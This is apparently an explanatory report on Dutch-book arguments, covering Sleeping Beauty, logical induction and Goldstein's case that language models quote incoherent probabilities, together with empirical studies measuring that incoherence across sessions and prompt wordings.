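A safe price of 1/3 doesn't settle what Beauty should believe, because her price also depends on how she makes decisions. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would bring about, while *evidential decision theory* evaluates it by what the agent should expect to happen if she performs it. The two theories usually recommend the same bets, but they recommend different bets for Beauty because she is in the same state of mind at both awakenings after tails and can be confident that she will make the same choice at both.

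Suppose a halfer wakes and considers betting 10 on heads. If she follows causal decision theory, she ignores the other awakening, since nothing she does now affects it. She wins 10 if the coin landed heads and loses 10 if it landed tails, so the bet is fair. If she follows evidential decision theory, accepting now is evidence that she accepts at the other awakening too. She then expects to lose 20 after tails, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 and she refuses it.

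The same reasoning gives a price for each combination of credence and decision theory.

| Credence in heads on waking | Price under causal theory | Price under evidential theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

An evidential thirder's price is too low because she counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and again when she calculates what the bet would cost her. Briggs constructs a Dutch book against her. On Sunday she pays 15 for a ticket that pays 30 on heads, and at each awakening she sells, for 5, a ticket that pays 25 on heads. She loses 5 overall whichever way the coin lands, since on heads she gains 15 and loses 20, and on tails she loses 15 and gains 5 twice. Briggs also proves that the two kinds of agent whose price is 1/3 are immune to Dutch books, and concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists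 halfers.

Evidential halfers may not be safe in other cases. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, presents a variant of the problem in which evidential decision theorists lose whether they are halfers or thirders. This Dutch book depends on the further assumption that an agent's choice can be evidence about what it would do in situations where its information is different but symmetric.

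Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, object to Hitchcock's assumption that Beauty's credence should match her fair betting odds. This assumption can fail even without sleep or memory loss. For example, someone sells tickets that pay out if a fair coin lands heads, and announces that buyers must take a second ticket at the same price if it lands tails. A sensible buyer will pay at most 1/3 of the prize for a ticket but still believe that heads has a probability of 1/2. Beauty's situation is similar, since the experiment adds a second losing bet exactly when the coin lands tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a reason to doubt that her loss comes from her beliefs alone, even though the bookie knows nothing that she doesn't.

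Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing, but they have other worries about Hitchcock's book and offer a new one against Lewis's version of halfing. Lewis gives heads a credence of 1/2 on waking and splits the other half between the two tails awakenings. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she rules out one tails awakening, and her credence in heads rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. A bookie can buy a ticket on heads from her for 1/2 on Sunday and sell it back for 2/3 on Monday, once she knows the day. She loses 1/6 however the coin lands. Both parties know what day it is, and there is only one bet on Monday whatever the result, so the objection about extra bets doesn't apply. But Briggs points out that a halfer can instead keep her credence in heads at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, and then the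 book fails.

Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, argues that a standard Bayesian model can represent the problem and that thirders satisfy the usual principles of rationality in it, which would explain why they are safe from Dutch books over time. Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, denies that betting odds and credences differ here, but argues that a halfer's exposure to a Dutch book doesn't show that she is irrational. Hitchcock's Dutch book seems to show that 1/2 is a bad price for Beauty to quote at every awakening, but it doesn't show that 1/2 is the wrong credence, because an evidential halfer never quotes that price.

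Hitchcock also applied the condition to the puzzle cases for Reflection, with mixed results. To exploit Talbott's spaghetti eater, the bookie may have to remember a dinner that the diner has forgotten, which the condition forbids. But the man who expects a drug to convince him that he can fly forgets nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a bookie who knows no more than he does can exploit him, although he seems reasonable in distrusting his future opinion. So a book may have to meet the condition to reveal a fault, but meeting it isn't enough.

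### Logical knowledge

A bookie may also know more mathematics than the agent. Suppose the agent has heard of Fermat's Last Theorem but doesn't know it has been proved, and prices a ticket on it at 0.95. A bookie who knows that the theorem is true buys the ticket for 0.95 and is certain to collect 1. The price violates the probability axioms if they require every logical or necessary truth to have probability 1. Meeting that requirement would take *logical omniscience*, which no person or computer has.

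Read literally, the no-deception condition excludes this Dutch book, because the bookie needs to know a fact that the agent doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that an agent who misses a complicated logical truth is arguably not unreasonable. But if a Dutch book is a sign of inconsistency, it doesn't matter what the bookie has to know, because whether beliefs are inconsistent depends only on the beliefs, not on whether anyone has noticed.

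These answers are compatible if prices can be incoherent without the agent being irrational. The prices in the school timetable example are incoherent if the exams don't fit into three slots, even if nobody can find this out. But it would be harsh to call the agent irrational for failing at a problem that may take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Pettigrew has proposed that a loss should count as sure only if the agent would lose in every world it can't rule out. By this standard, the price of 0.95 doesn't lead to a sure loss if someone who hasn't seen the proof of Fermat's theorem can't rule out that it is false. The London agent's loss is still sure, because the agent can easily see that tomorrow can't be both wet and dry.

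Excusing agents for every relation they fail to notice would excuse careless ones too, even an agent that never adds up its prices. We need a standard for how much logic an agent should notice in limited time.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) limits the bookie's computing power instead of requiring the agent to know every logical truth. The agent publishes prices for mathematical claims every day, while a separate program slowly proves theorems. The bookies are *traders*, computer programs that decide each day what to buy and sell at the published prices. The number of steps a trader takes to choose its trades on day *n* can grow only polynomially with *n*.

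A trader *exploits* the agent if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without bound. A gain or loss is possible if it is consistent, as far as basic logic goes, with what the theorem prover has established so far. The agent satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it. Suppose that every day the agent prices a new claim at 0.60 and its negation at 0.50. A simple trader can sell the agent both tickets each day and gain 100 over 1,000 days without risking a loss. The trader's gains keep growing, so the agent fails the criterion. An agent that made the same mistake on only twenty days would lose 2 to this trader and could still satisfy the criterion.

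Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets the criterion. It simulates a growing list of traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines their orders. It then looks for prices at which the combined orders can make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices.

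The resulting prices approach a coherent probability distribution over time. They also reflect patterns before the proofs are available. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the agent learns to price them near 1, even when each proof would take far too long to find. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in distant digits of π, the agent learns to price each possible value of such a digit at about 0.1.

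So the agent doesn't have to notice every logical relation, but it can't keep missing one that an efficient trader could exploit forever. The guarantee only covers the long run, so the prices on any particular day may be incoherent, and a trader may make a limited profit from them. The algorithm is also much too slow for practical use, partly because the agent has to do more computation than the traders it resists.

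Most of the books described for language models need very little logic. The bookie only has to add two numbers to exploit prices on a win, a draw and "win or draw". A model that can do the addition may still be exploitable if it is never given the three prices together.

### Three bets in three sessions

Goldstein constructs a Dutch book against a language model from three bets, on A, on B and on "A or B", at prices that violate additivity. He says in a footnote that it meets the no-deception condition because the bookie need not have more information than the agent. He thinks this potentially makes it more powerful than the books in the Sleeping Beauty debate. But his results mainly concern a model that answers in separate sessions, and the footnote doesn't discuss what each session has access to. The analysis that follows is this report's, not Goldstein's.

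Suppose a model quotes the earlier football prices of 0.45 for a home win, 0.30 for a draw and 0.70 for "the home side wins or draws". It uses greedy selection, so it quotes the same price whenever it gets the same question. The bookie, who has already asked for all three prices, fixes three bets in advance, opens three new sessions and offers one bet in each. The model buys "win" in one session, buys "draw" in another and sells "win or draw" in the third. As before, it loses 0.05 whatever the result.

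The bookie needs no information about the match that the model lacks, and makes the same three offers whoever wins. The number of sessions doesn't depend on the result either. Goldstein's comparison with Sleeping Beauty is right in this respect, because the Sleeping Beauty experiment adds a bet only when the coin lands tails.

However, the bookie has information about the other bets that each session lacks. The session about "win or draw" contains only that question, and nothing in it suggests that 0.70 is too low. The price is too low only in comparison with 0.45 and 0.30, which are in other transcripts. The bookie needed all three prices to choose which tickets to buy and which to sell. If the agent is a single session, the plan therefore uses information that the agent lacks, and it fails the condition as Goldstein words it. If the agent is the underlying model, the answer is less clear,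 because the same model produced all three prices but never processed them together.

Briggs's version depends on what would happen if each session knew everything about the arrangement. One could test this by describing all three bets in each prompt. The model might then quote 0.75 for "win or draw", and the Dutch book would disappear. But this alone can't excuse the original prices. The London agent would also refuse to pay 1.10 for its two tickets if it saw them side by side. If such a refusal were an excuse, no Dutch book would count against anyone.

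A better test is whether learning about the other bets would give the agent new evidence about the event. Beauty gets such evidence if she finds out that the bookie comes only on Mondays, because she then knows what day it is. A session that learns the prices from the other sessions for a win and a draw gets no new evidence about the football match, provided that those sessions used the same model and no outside sources. It may discover that its own price doesn't fit with the other two, but that is the kind of mistake a Dutch book is supposed to reveal. By this test, the book meets Briggs's condition. It wouldn't clearly meet it if one session had searched the web for injury reports, because that session's price would then give the others evidence about the match.

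*The Puzzle of the Hats*, by Bovens and Rabinowicz, shows why this difference in evidence matters. Three rational players each get a white or a black hat at random. While the room is dark, each has a credence of 3/4 that the hats are not all the same colour, so the group pays 3 for a ticket that pays 4 if this is true. When the lights come on, each player sees only the other two hats. At least one player always sees two matching hats, and that player's credence falls to 1/2. The bookie, who doesn't need to see any of the hats, asks for a volunteer to sell an identical ticket for 2, buys one, and leaves the group 1 poorer.

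Every player's credences are coherent, and the players disagree only because they have seen different hats. The book also leaves out a reason not to sell. If all three hats match, the other players will volunteer anyway. If only two match, the player who sees those two is the only volunteer, and the group loses 2 on the sale. A player who cares about the group's money should therefore not volunteer. As with Beauty, the right price to quote depends on what happens at other points where someone makes the same kind of decision.

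The three sessions can't explain their mismatch in the same way, because they run the same trained model and a question about a draw is not evidence that a draw is likely. This supports Goldstein's view that the book reveals a fault in the model's answers taken together. It doesn't show that any one session should have answered differently, since each price might belong to a coherent set. Beauty can make a plan on Sunday that covers all her awakenings. A session that starts with one question about football has had no chance to do this, though the model's developers or the prompt may have supplied a plan.

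When a model's answers are sampled, its price for the same bet can differ between sessions, which gives the bookie another advantage. The bookie still has no special knowledge of the event, but the model isn't told in any session that the bookie will hold it only to the quotes that favor the bookie. A profit made this way shows that the model's answers vary, but doesn't show that its average prices are incoherent. For example, if a model prices a bet on rain at 0.55 and 0.65 equally often, and a bet on a dry day at 0.45 and 0.35 equally often, the average prices are 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.

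The bookie meets every version of the condition if it asks all three football questions in one session and tells the model about each bet as it is made. The model's earlier prices of 0.45 and 0.30 are then in its context when it prices "win or draw", so an answer of 0.70 would be hard to excuse. But Goldstein accepts that, within a single conversation, a model may be able to avoid his incoherence results.

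## Why a next-word predictor may quote incoherent prices

The three-session book against a language model assumed that the model's prices were incoherent. Goldstein argues that a model will quote such prices because, when asked for a probability, it predicts which number is likely to come next in the text rather than estimating how likely the event is. He thinks the predicted numbers will break the probability axioms even when the token probabilities behind them are perfectly coherent.

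Goldstein's first example uses yes-or-no questions. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model gives "yes" a token probability of 0.4 for "is A true?", 0.4 for "is B true?" and 0.8 for "is A or B true?". These figures are consistent, since 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.8. But with greedy selection the model answers no, no and yes, which contradict one another. Some philosophers would tolerate this because they think a speaker may give the most likely answer to each question. Goldstein grants that the example won't convince them and turns to bets, where the contradiction costs money.

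### Three hypotheses and a 40-dollar loss

In Goldstein's main example, A is the event that Ames gets a certain job and B is the event that Brand gets it. The model spreads its token probabilities over three hypotheses about how likely these events are.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
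| Third hypothesis | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Most probable answer | | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Weighted average | | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Each hypothesis is coherent, because its figures for A and B add up to its figure for "A or B". When a user asks how likely A is, the model gives "30%" a token probability of 0.4, "10%" 0.3 and "20%" 0.3, so greedy selection returns 30%. For B it returns 40% in the same way. For "A or B", however, the second and third hypotheses both give 30%, so that answer has a token probability of 0.6 and greedy selection returns it instead of 70%.

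Under the Casino prompt, where each bet pays $100, the model therefore buys a bet on A for $30, buys a bet on B for $40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30.

| Who gets the job | Buys A (30) | Buys B (40) | Sells "A or B" (30) | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | +70 | −40 | −70 | −40 |
| Brand | −30 | +60 | −70 | −40 |
| Someone else | −30 | −40 | +30 | −40 |

The model loses 40 dollars in every outcome. The three stakes total 300 dollars, so the guaranteed profit is about 13 cents per dollar staked.

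The loss arises because the most probable answers to separate questions need not add up. The first hypothesis gives the most probable answer on A and on B only because the other two split their combined weight of 0.6 between different numbers. On "A or B" the other two give the same number, so that number becomes the most probable answer. If the model had taken all three answers from the first hypothesis, it would have quoted 30%, 40% and 70%, which are coherent.

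A weighted average doesn't have this problem, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so here 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46. Goldstein points out that a person who was unsure which hypothesis gave the true chances would average them, and could then bet without risking a Dutch book. Medians would fail here, because the first two add up to 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, while the third is 0.30.

With sampling, the model can quote different prices for the same bet, and a bookie can profit from the difference. Over ten separate sessions, the bookie has a 97% chance of getting both a $30 quote and a $10 quote for A. Goldstein concludes that sampling makes the model even less coherent than greedy selection does.

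This is true of the individual quotes, but their averages are the coherent figures in the last row of the first table. A bookie who had to accept the first quote for each bet would therefore gain nothing on average from the three-bet book. That result depends on sampling from the original token probabilities, but chatbots often use settings that favour probable tokens. One such setting squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The average quotes in this example would then be about 0.22, 0.27 and 0.42, and a bookie could expect to profit even without choosing among quotes.

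Goldstein makes a parallel argument about choices. A model that spreads its token probabilities over rankings of three options may choose the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, each with a token probability of 0.6. Someone could then charge it a small fee for every swap until it was back at the option it started with.

### The conditions behind the result

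Goldstein's argument assumes *semantic coherence*, meaning that the token probabilities are consistent with the logical relations between the propositions the texts express. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for "is A true?" must give "no" the same probability for "is A not true?". For numerical answers, the same three hypotheses and weights must account for the token probabilities on every question. The answers of 30% for A and 40% for B both come from the first hypothesis, so the answer 70% for "A or B" must have a token probability of at least 0.4.

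Goldstein offers this as an ideal, and real models fall short of it. His example is the "reversal curse": a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be unable to say who the first woman to travel to space was. He reports that GPT-4 had this problem much less often than GPT-3. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found another kind of failure. They sampled 16 answers to each two-step question, and 16 more to the second step alone, with the answer to the first step supplied. The second step alone is logically easier, yet on 31% of questions the model's answers agreed with one another more on the full question. Some of these cases may be noise, since 16 answers give only a rough estimate of agreement.

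A model that lacks semantic coherence can still be Dutch-booked. Asher and Bhar, in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), predict Dutch books against language models for a more direct reason: a model may give two equivalent sentences different probabilities. They report that ChatGPT failed to recognize such equivalences. By Goldstein's argument, fixing this wouldn't be enough, because selecting the most probable answer could reintroduce incoherence.

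The model must also be uncertain enough about the right number. Goldstein requires the leading hypothesis to have a weight below one half, because a hypothesis with more than half the weight determines every answer under greedy selection. If the first hypothesis in the table had a weight of 0.55, the model would answer 30%, 40% and 70%.

The incoherence also depends on where the other hypotheses agree. In the main example they disagree with each other about A and about B, but agree on a figure for "A or B" that differs from the leading hypothesis's figure. If the third hypothesis were 0.20, 0.15 and 0.35 instead, no two hypotheses would agree on any figure, and the greedy answers would again be 30%, 40% and 70%. Agreement is more likely when models answer in round numbers, and a bookie can look for it across many questions.

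Goldstein has a second version for cases without such agreement. Someone asks the model with the altered third hypothesis whether the likelihood of "A or B" is 30% or 35%. It outputs "yes" with a token probability of 0.6, although its answers of 30% for A and 40% for B imply 70%. This inconsistency doesn't provide a Dutch book by itself, because nothing obvious would settle a bet on how likely an outcome was, whereas a bet on who gets the job settles when someone gets it.

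Finally, the questions must come in separate sessions, because a model with its earlier answers of 30% and 40% in context may simply add them.

### Whether the incoherence is guaranteed

In his detailed statement of the result, Goldstein says that a model that satisfies these assumptions and selects greedily will give incoherent answers to some set of questions. He makes stronger claims in his title, that language models can "never" be ideally rational, and in his abstract, that their probabilistic predictions are "guaranteed" to be incoherent. Whether a deployed system satisfies the assumptions depends on how it gets from token probabilities to the final number.

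A program could read the token probability of each possible answer and report the weighted average. It could also ask the same question many times and average the sampled answers, which would give nearly the same result. In Goldstein's example, either method would produce prices of about 0.21, 0.25 and 0.46. The neural network would still be a next-word predictor, so the fault in this example is in the rule for selecting an answer. Goldstein cites existing forecasting work that pools forecasts from several models, though the purpose there is accuracy.

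Averaging a model's sampled answers can't repair incoherence that doesn't come from the spread of those answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, the main model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the same answer in all five passes for 95% of questions, so averaging made its answers only modestly more coherent. If it had the token probabilities in Goldstein's example, five sampled answers about A would all agree only about 1.5% of the time. Most of its incoherence therefore seems to come from giving nearly fixed but mutually inconsistent answers to related questions, rather than from the spread that Goldstein describes.

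Reasoning before answering weakens the guarantee in a different way. Suppose the model writes down the three hypotheses and their weights, followed by "0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 =". A good predictor will then give 21 a probability close to 1 as the continuation. Goldstein allows earlier answers in a session to make the next one nearly certain, and the model's working can do the same within a single answer. A model could in principle be coherent across separate sessions if it calculated correctly in each.

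Even if a model calculates each price correctly, its prices could still disagree unless it arrives at the same hypotheses and weights every time. In a session with a question about Ames, it may consider her experience, while in another about "Ames or Brand" it may start from the number of applicants. Matta and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning improved measures such as calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy, but didn't restore coherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* finds that reasoning and the ability to run code greatly improve how models update probabilities on evidence. But a model can update well within one session and still start from different assumptions in the next.

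Reinforcement learning after pre-training raises a harder problem for Goldstein. His case for expecting uncertainty about numbers depends largely on the model being a next-word predictor in the sense that its training rewards it for matching existing text. After reinforcement learning, its training no longer rewards only that. Goldstein calls reinforcement learning irrelevant in a footnote because the trained model still produces text from token probabilities, but this only shows that it is a next-word predictor in the different sense that it outputs a probability distribution over tokens.

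Suppose developers train a model to forecast events and penalize it by the square of its error, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If events like "A or B" happen 46% of the time, the average penalty is 0.248 for an answer of 0.46 and 0.274 for an answer of 0.30. So the training favours answering 0.46 every time over spreading token probabilities between 0.30 and 0.70. With enough of this training on A, B and "A or B", the model's answers would approach 0.21, 0.25 and 0.46, which are coherent.

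Other rewards could have the opposite effect. If human raters prefer forecasts that sound decisive, training might make a model certain of numbers that don't add up. Some evidence on preferences weakly supports this. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 models for cyclic choices. The models generally avoided them, and the exceptions were all versions that Meta had further trained for chat or for following instructions. So further training doesn't reliably remove incoherence, but the models' general avoidance of cyclic choices undermines the claim that the architecture guarantees it.

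### Goldstein's replies

Goldstein considers two ways token probabilities might avoid his result. The first is to be *extreme*, with all the probability on a single number. The model might average the hypotheses in an earlier layer of the network and then give the result a token probability of 1, or it might adopt the first hypothesis and give each of its figures a token probability of 1. Either policy would produce coherent prices.

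He replies that training works against this. Developers add a *regularization* term to the training objective to stop a model from fitting its data too closely, and he says that in language models this term penalizes extreme predictions. He also argues that texts differ about how likely things are, so a model that predicts them accurately will give several numbers some probability.

The second reason is stronger. Weight decay, a common form of regularization, penalizes large weights and affects confident predictions only indirectly. Models can also be nearly certain of the next token when the text leaves little doubt, as after "the United States of". Goldstein is right that bare questions about likelihood usually leave more doubt, because different writers would answer them differently. But this depends on the texts and the training objective, and he concedes that a model with extreme token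 probabilities may be conceptually possible.

The second escape is to give up semantic coherence. In the yes-or-no example, the model could answer no to the separate questions about A and B and let those answers determine its answer to "is A or B true?" It would then give "no" a token probability of 1 on that question, or just enough to make it the more likely answer, such as 0.51. Its answers would agree, but its token probabilities would no longer fit the relation between the questions.

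Goldstein doubts that a general procedure of this kind exists but leaves the question open. Treating simple sentences as primary and complex ones as secondary isn't enough. For example, if exactly one of three simple claims must be true, a model that has answered no to two of them is committed to answering yes to the third, whatever token probability it would otherwise have given that answer. He also argues that such a procedure would make the model worse at predicting text. People who accept A tend to accept "A or B", so if writers often accept A or B individually, they will also often accept "A or B", and a model that always predicts they will reject it will be wrong.

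Giving coherent answers may reduce the model's predictive accuracy only slightly, though. In the job example, the accurate token probabilities for "A or B" are 0.6 for 30% and 0.4 for 70%. A model could move just over 0.1 of probability to 70%, and greedy selection would then return 30%, 40% and 70%. The standard training loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, would rise from about 0.673 to 0.693 on that question. Pre-training discourages the change, but weakly enough that later training for consistent answers might outweigh it. Goldstein says that researchers would need to measure the trade-off. For readers who reject his assumptions, he offers the result as a description of what a model would have to do to give coherent answers.

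### Two authors who disagree

Goldstein also expects training for accuracy to move token probabilities towards semantic coherence, with exceptions such as the reversal curse. In a single-author preprint without outside peer review, Dragonevskiy describes a case in which perfect accuracy moves them away from it.

Suppose two authors wrote equal amounts of a model's training text. One always says that a certain painting is by Vermeer, and the other always denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time and the second 20%. A perfect predictor of this text uses the style of a question as a clue to who is writing. After a formal question, it gives "yes" a token probability of 0.8, because there is an 80% chance that the first author is writing. After the same question in an informal style, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.2.

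Dragonevskiy treats these token probabilities as betting prices, whereas the Casino prompt has the model state a price. A bookie can ask formally and sell the model a bet that pays 1 if Vermeer painted the picture for 0.80, then ask informally and buy the same bet from it for 0.20. The payouts cancel, so the bookie keeps 0.60 whoever painted the picture. More generally, suppose a text by the first author is formal with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and a text by the second is informal with the same probability. The two prices are then (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and the bookie gains the difference, ρ, on each pair of unit bets.

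The guaranteed profit per unit of total stake is ρ/2, because the stakes on the two bets total 2. Dragonevskiy's theorem gives it as ρ, although the preprint limits the total stake to 1 in its definitions and uses half the price gap in its training experiments. In the Vermeer example, the correct figure is 0.30, which is also how far each price must move for the two to meet at 0.50.

This incoherence is already present in the token probabilities, whereas Goldstein's comes from selecting one answer. Averaging repeated answers to the formal question would therefore still give 0.80, but averaging across both styles would remove the gap. The prices are coherent within either style. After a formal question, for example, the model would price "the painting is not by Vermeer" at 0.20, so a tester who used only formal questions would find no incoherence.

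Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor can reasonably treat style as evidence about the author, but argues that style stops being relevant when people use the model. A user chooses whether to ask formally, and that choice is not evidence about who painted the picture. The preprint therefore describes the defect as a mismatch between simulating texts and answering questions, not as a mistake in the use of evidence. This seems right, and the mismatch is closely related to Goldstein's. In both cases, someone treats a prediction about what a text will say as a judgement about whether a claim is true.

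Dragonevskiy adds that more data or a larger model can't remove the gap, and that only a term in the training objective that compares contexts can. The first claim is true if the extra data contain the same mixture of authors, because the theorem already assumes perfect prediction. But developers can also remove the gap without a new term, by changing the training text. If they then trained the model on answers from one author who responded identically to formal and informal questions, the ordinary objective would reward equal prices. Chatbot developers do something like this when they train a model to answer as a single assistant, though the training may not cover every style a bookie could use.

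## Measured incoherence in language models and ways to reduce it

Goldstein's argument gives reasons to expect incoherent prices from language models, but no estimate of how incoherent they are. To measure this, researchers ask a model for the probabilities of related events and check whether the answers allow a Dutch book. They don't have to wait to see what happens, so they can test forecasts about the distant future as easily as forecasts about tomorrow.

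### Tests of single relations

Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England. The models gave a probability for each event and for combinations such as "rainy and cold" and "rainy or cold". The answers should satisfy certain equations, for example

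P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) = 0.

All four models broke these equations, though the larger ones by less. The left-hand side tended to be too high when it had more plus terms than minus terms, as it does in people's answers. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models, like people, shift each answer towards one half, as if they were combining a small sample of evidence with a prior expectation of even chances.

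Suppose a model starts from coherent probabilities but moves each one a tenth of the way towards 0.5 before answering. If the three probabilities in the equation are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, it will answer 0.32, 0.23 and 0.50. The first two now add up to 0.55 instead of 0.50, so a bookie can sell the model the two separate tickets, buy the combined one from it, and keep 0.05. The same shift leaves an event and its negation coherent, since 0.30 and 0.70 become 0.32 and 0.68, so checking only negations would not reveal the problem.

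Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built a wider set of checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). In their example, a model gives both the Democratic and the Republican party a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. On questions drawn from news articles, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini failed the check on an event and its negation in 43% of cases, so a pull towards 50% can't fully explain the incoherence.

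Developers more often test for *calibration*, which requires that events a model prices at 0.70 happen about 70% of the time. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (2026), argue that calibration isn't enough because a calibrated model can still be incoherent. Suppose a test asks, for many jobs with three candidates each, whether each candidate will get the job and whether each will not. Exactly half of the statements are true, so a model that answers 0.50 every time is perfectly calibrated. But its prices for the three candidates add up to 1.50, even though only one of them can get the job.

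### Fourteen questions about a stock

*Dutch Books for Language Models* tests all the relations among its questions at once, using the linear program described earlier. The researchers picked two stocks at random for each of 50 trading days between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they showed a model the last 60 daily returns without naming the stock, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a particular range or combination of ranges. With four ranges, there are 14 such events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked each question in a separate session.

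The researchers concentrated on GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI had released shortly before the period began, so it couldn't have learned the returns in training. A bookie betting against the model could guarantee an average profit of 0.0021 per dollar staked, or about $2 on total stakes of $1,000. The guaranteed profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

The other 14 models in the study were all less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. The worst was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit against it of 0.199, nearly a hundred times the figure for GPT-OSS-120B. At that level, any coherent set of prices would differ from the model's by about 0.2 or more on at least one event. The 14 included recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models aren't necessarily more coherent. Some of the differences may come from the reasoning settings, since the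 researchers used each provider's default. They had also chosen GPT-OSS-120B for close study because it looked unusually coherent in early trials on other data.

Accuracy varied much less, with the average squared error (the *Brier score*) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. Part of this contrast comes from the units. If an event has a probability of 0.30, a perfect forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and a model that forecasts 0.40 has 0.21 + 0.10² = 0.22. An error of 0.10 in the price thus adds only 0.01 to the score, but it can add as much as 0.10 to the guaranteed profit.

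The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The models differed more clearly in coherence than in accuracy. The difference in profit was statistically clear for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the difference in squared error was clear for only 32. Since coherent prices can still be poor forecasts, the correlation may just reflect that well-trained models tend to be better at both.

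The researchers also asked GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. The average profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the average for the next trading day. It will be years before anyone can score those long-range forecasts for accuracy.

### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

Questions about two stocks together made the prices less coherent. The researchers asked about 14 events for each stock and 16 joint events, such as "stock A in the top range and stock B in the bottom one". Adding the joint events raised the average guaranteed profit by 0.0024. Some increase was likely anyway, because pricing more events never lowers the guaranteed profit.

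To separate the two effects, they compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were linked. Each set had the four ranges for stock A and four joint events. In the closely linked sets, the joint events together made up one of stock A's ranges, so their prices had to add up to the price of that range. In the other sets, each joint event fell within a different range, and its price only had to be no higher than the price of that range. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the closely linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days, so the increase didn't come only from the number of questions.

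Changes to the wording mattered more. Adding the number of past returns in each range made the answers more coherent, but telling the model to count them itself and then apply judgment made the answers much less coherent. This may be because the model counted or adjusted differently in different sessions. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot.

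Irrelevant remarks from the user had some of the largest effects, increasing the profit by up to about ten times. The two worst were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a remark that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Even saying that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70%, made the answers significantly less coherent.

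A number like 70% can cause incoherence by pulling all of a model's answers towards it. If the model moves each price a tenth of the way towards 0.70, the price of an event rises from 0.30 to 0.34 while the price of its negation stays at 0.70, so the two prices add up to 1.04.

The gut-feeling remark is harder to interpret than the others because the researchers attached it to every question. One session's prompt gave the user's guess for an event as 70%, while another's gave the same guess for its negation. It might be reasonable for a model to treat the guess as weak evidence, in which case the sessions would disagree because they had received different evidence, as the players in the hats puzzle did. The remarks about coffee and phone batteries contain no evidence about the events, so they cannot justify disagreement in this way.

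A model's prices can also depend on the language and answer format of the question, at least in small models. Dragonevskiy tested four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. He treated the probability a model gave to the token "yes" or "true" as its price for the claim. Within one format, incoherence was low enough to meet the criterion he had set in advance for abandoning the project. The median profit was 0.024 for the smallest model and almost zero for the largest. But when he compared prices for the same claim asked as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English, the average profit was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest.

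The largest model had a low median partly because it was nearly certain of almost everything, and prices of only 0 and 1 are coherent as long as they don't conflict. Its answers sometimes did conflict. For negations and rewordings, the median profit against it was 0.43 on questions about which of two mountains is higher and 0.48 on questions about which of two rivers is longer. A book of two such bets can guarantee at most 0.5, which happens when a model is certain of both a claim and its negation.

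### One session or several

GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when the researchers asked all 14 questions in a single prompt. The remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also helped, but asking about two less closely related events together made the answers less coherent than asking about each alone. So the model can apply the addition rule when the prompt includes the events that the rule connects, but it doesn't seem to benefit just from having more questions in the prompt.

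*From Prompts to Posteriors* found a similar difference with questions about politics, business and world events. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on 30 scenarios. Ten paired an event with its negation, ten were series of six nested events, and ten were pairs of questions that described the same event in different words. When the researchers asked each question in a separate session, almost every combination of model and type of relation had violations in more than half of its scenarios.

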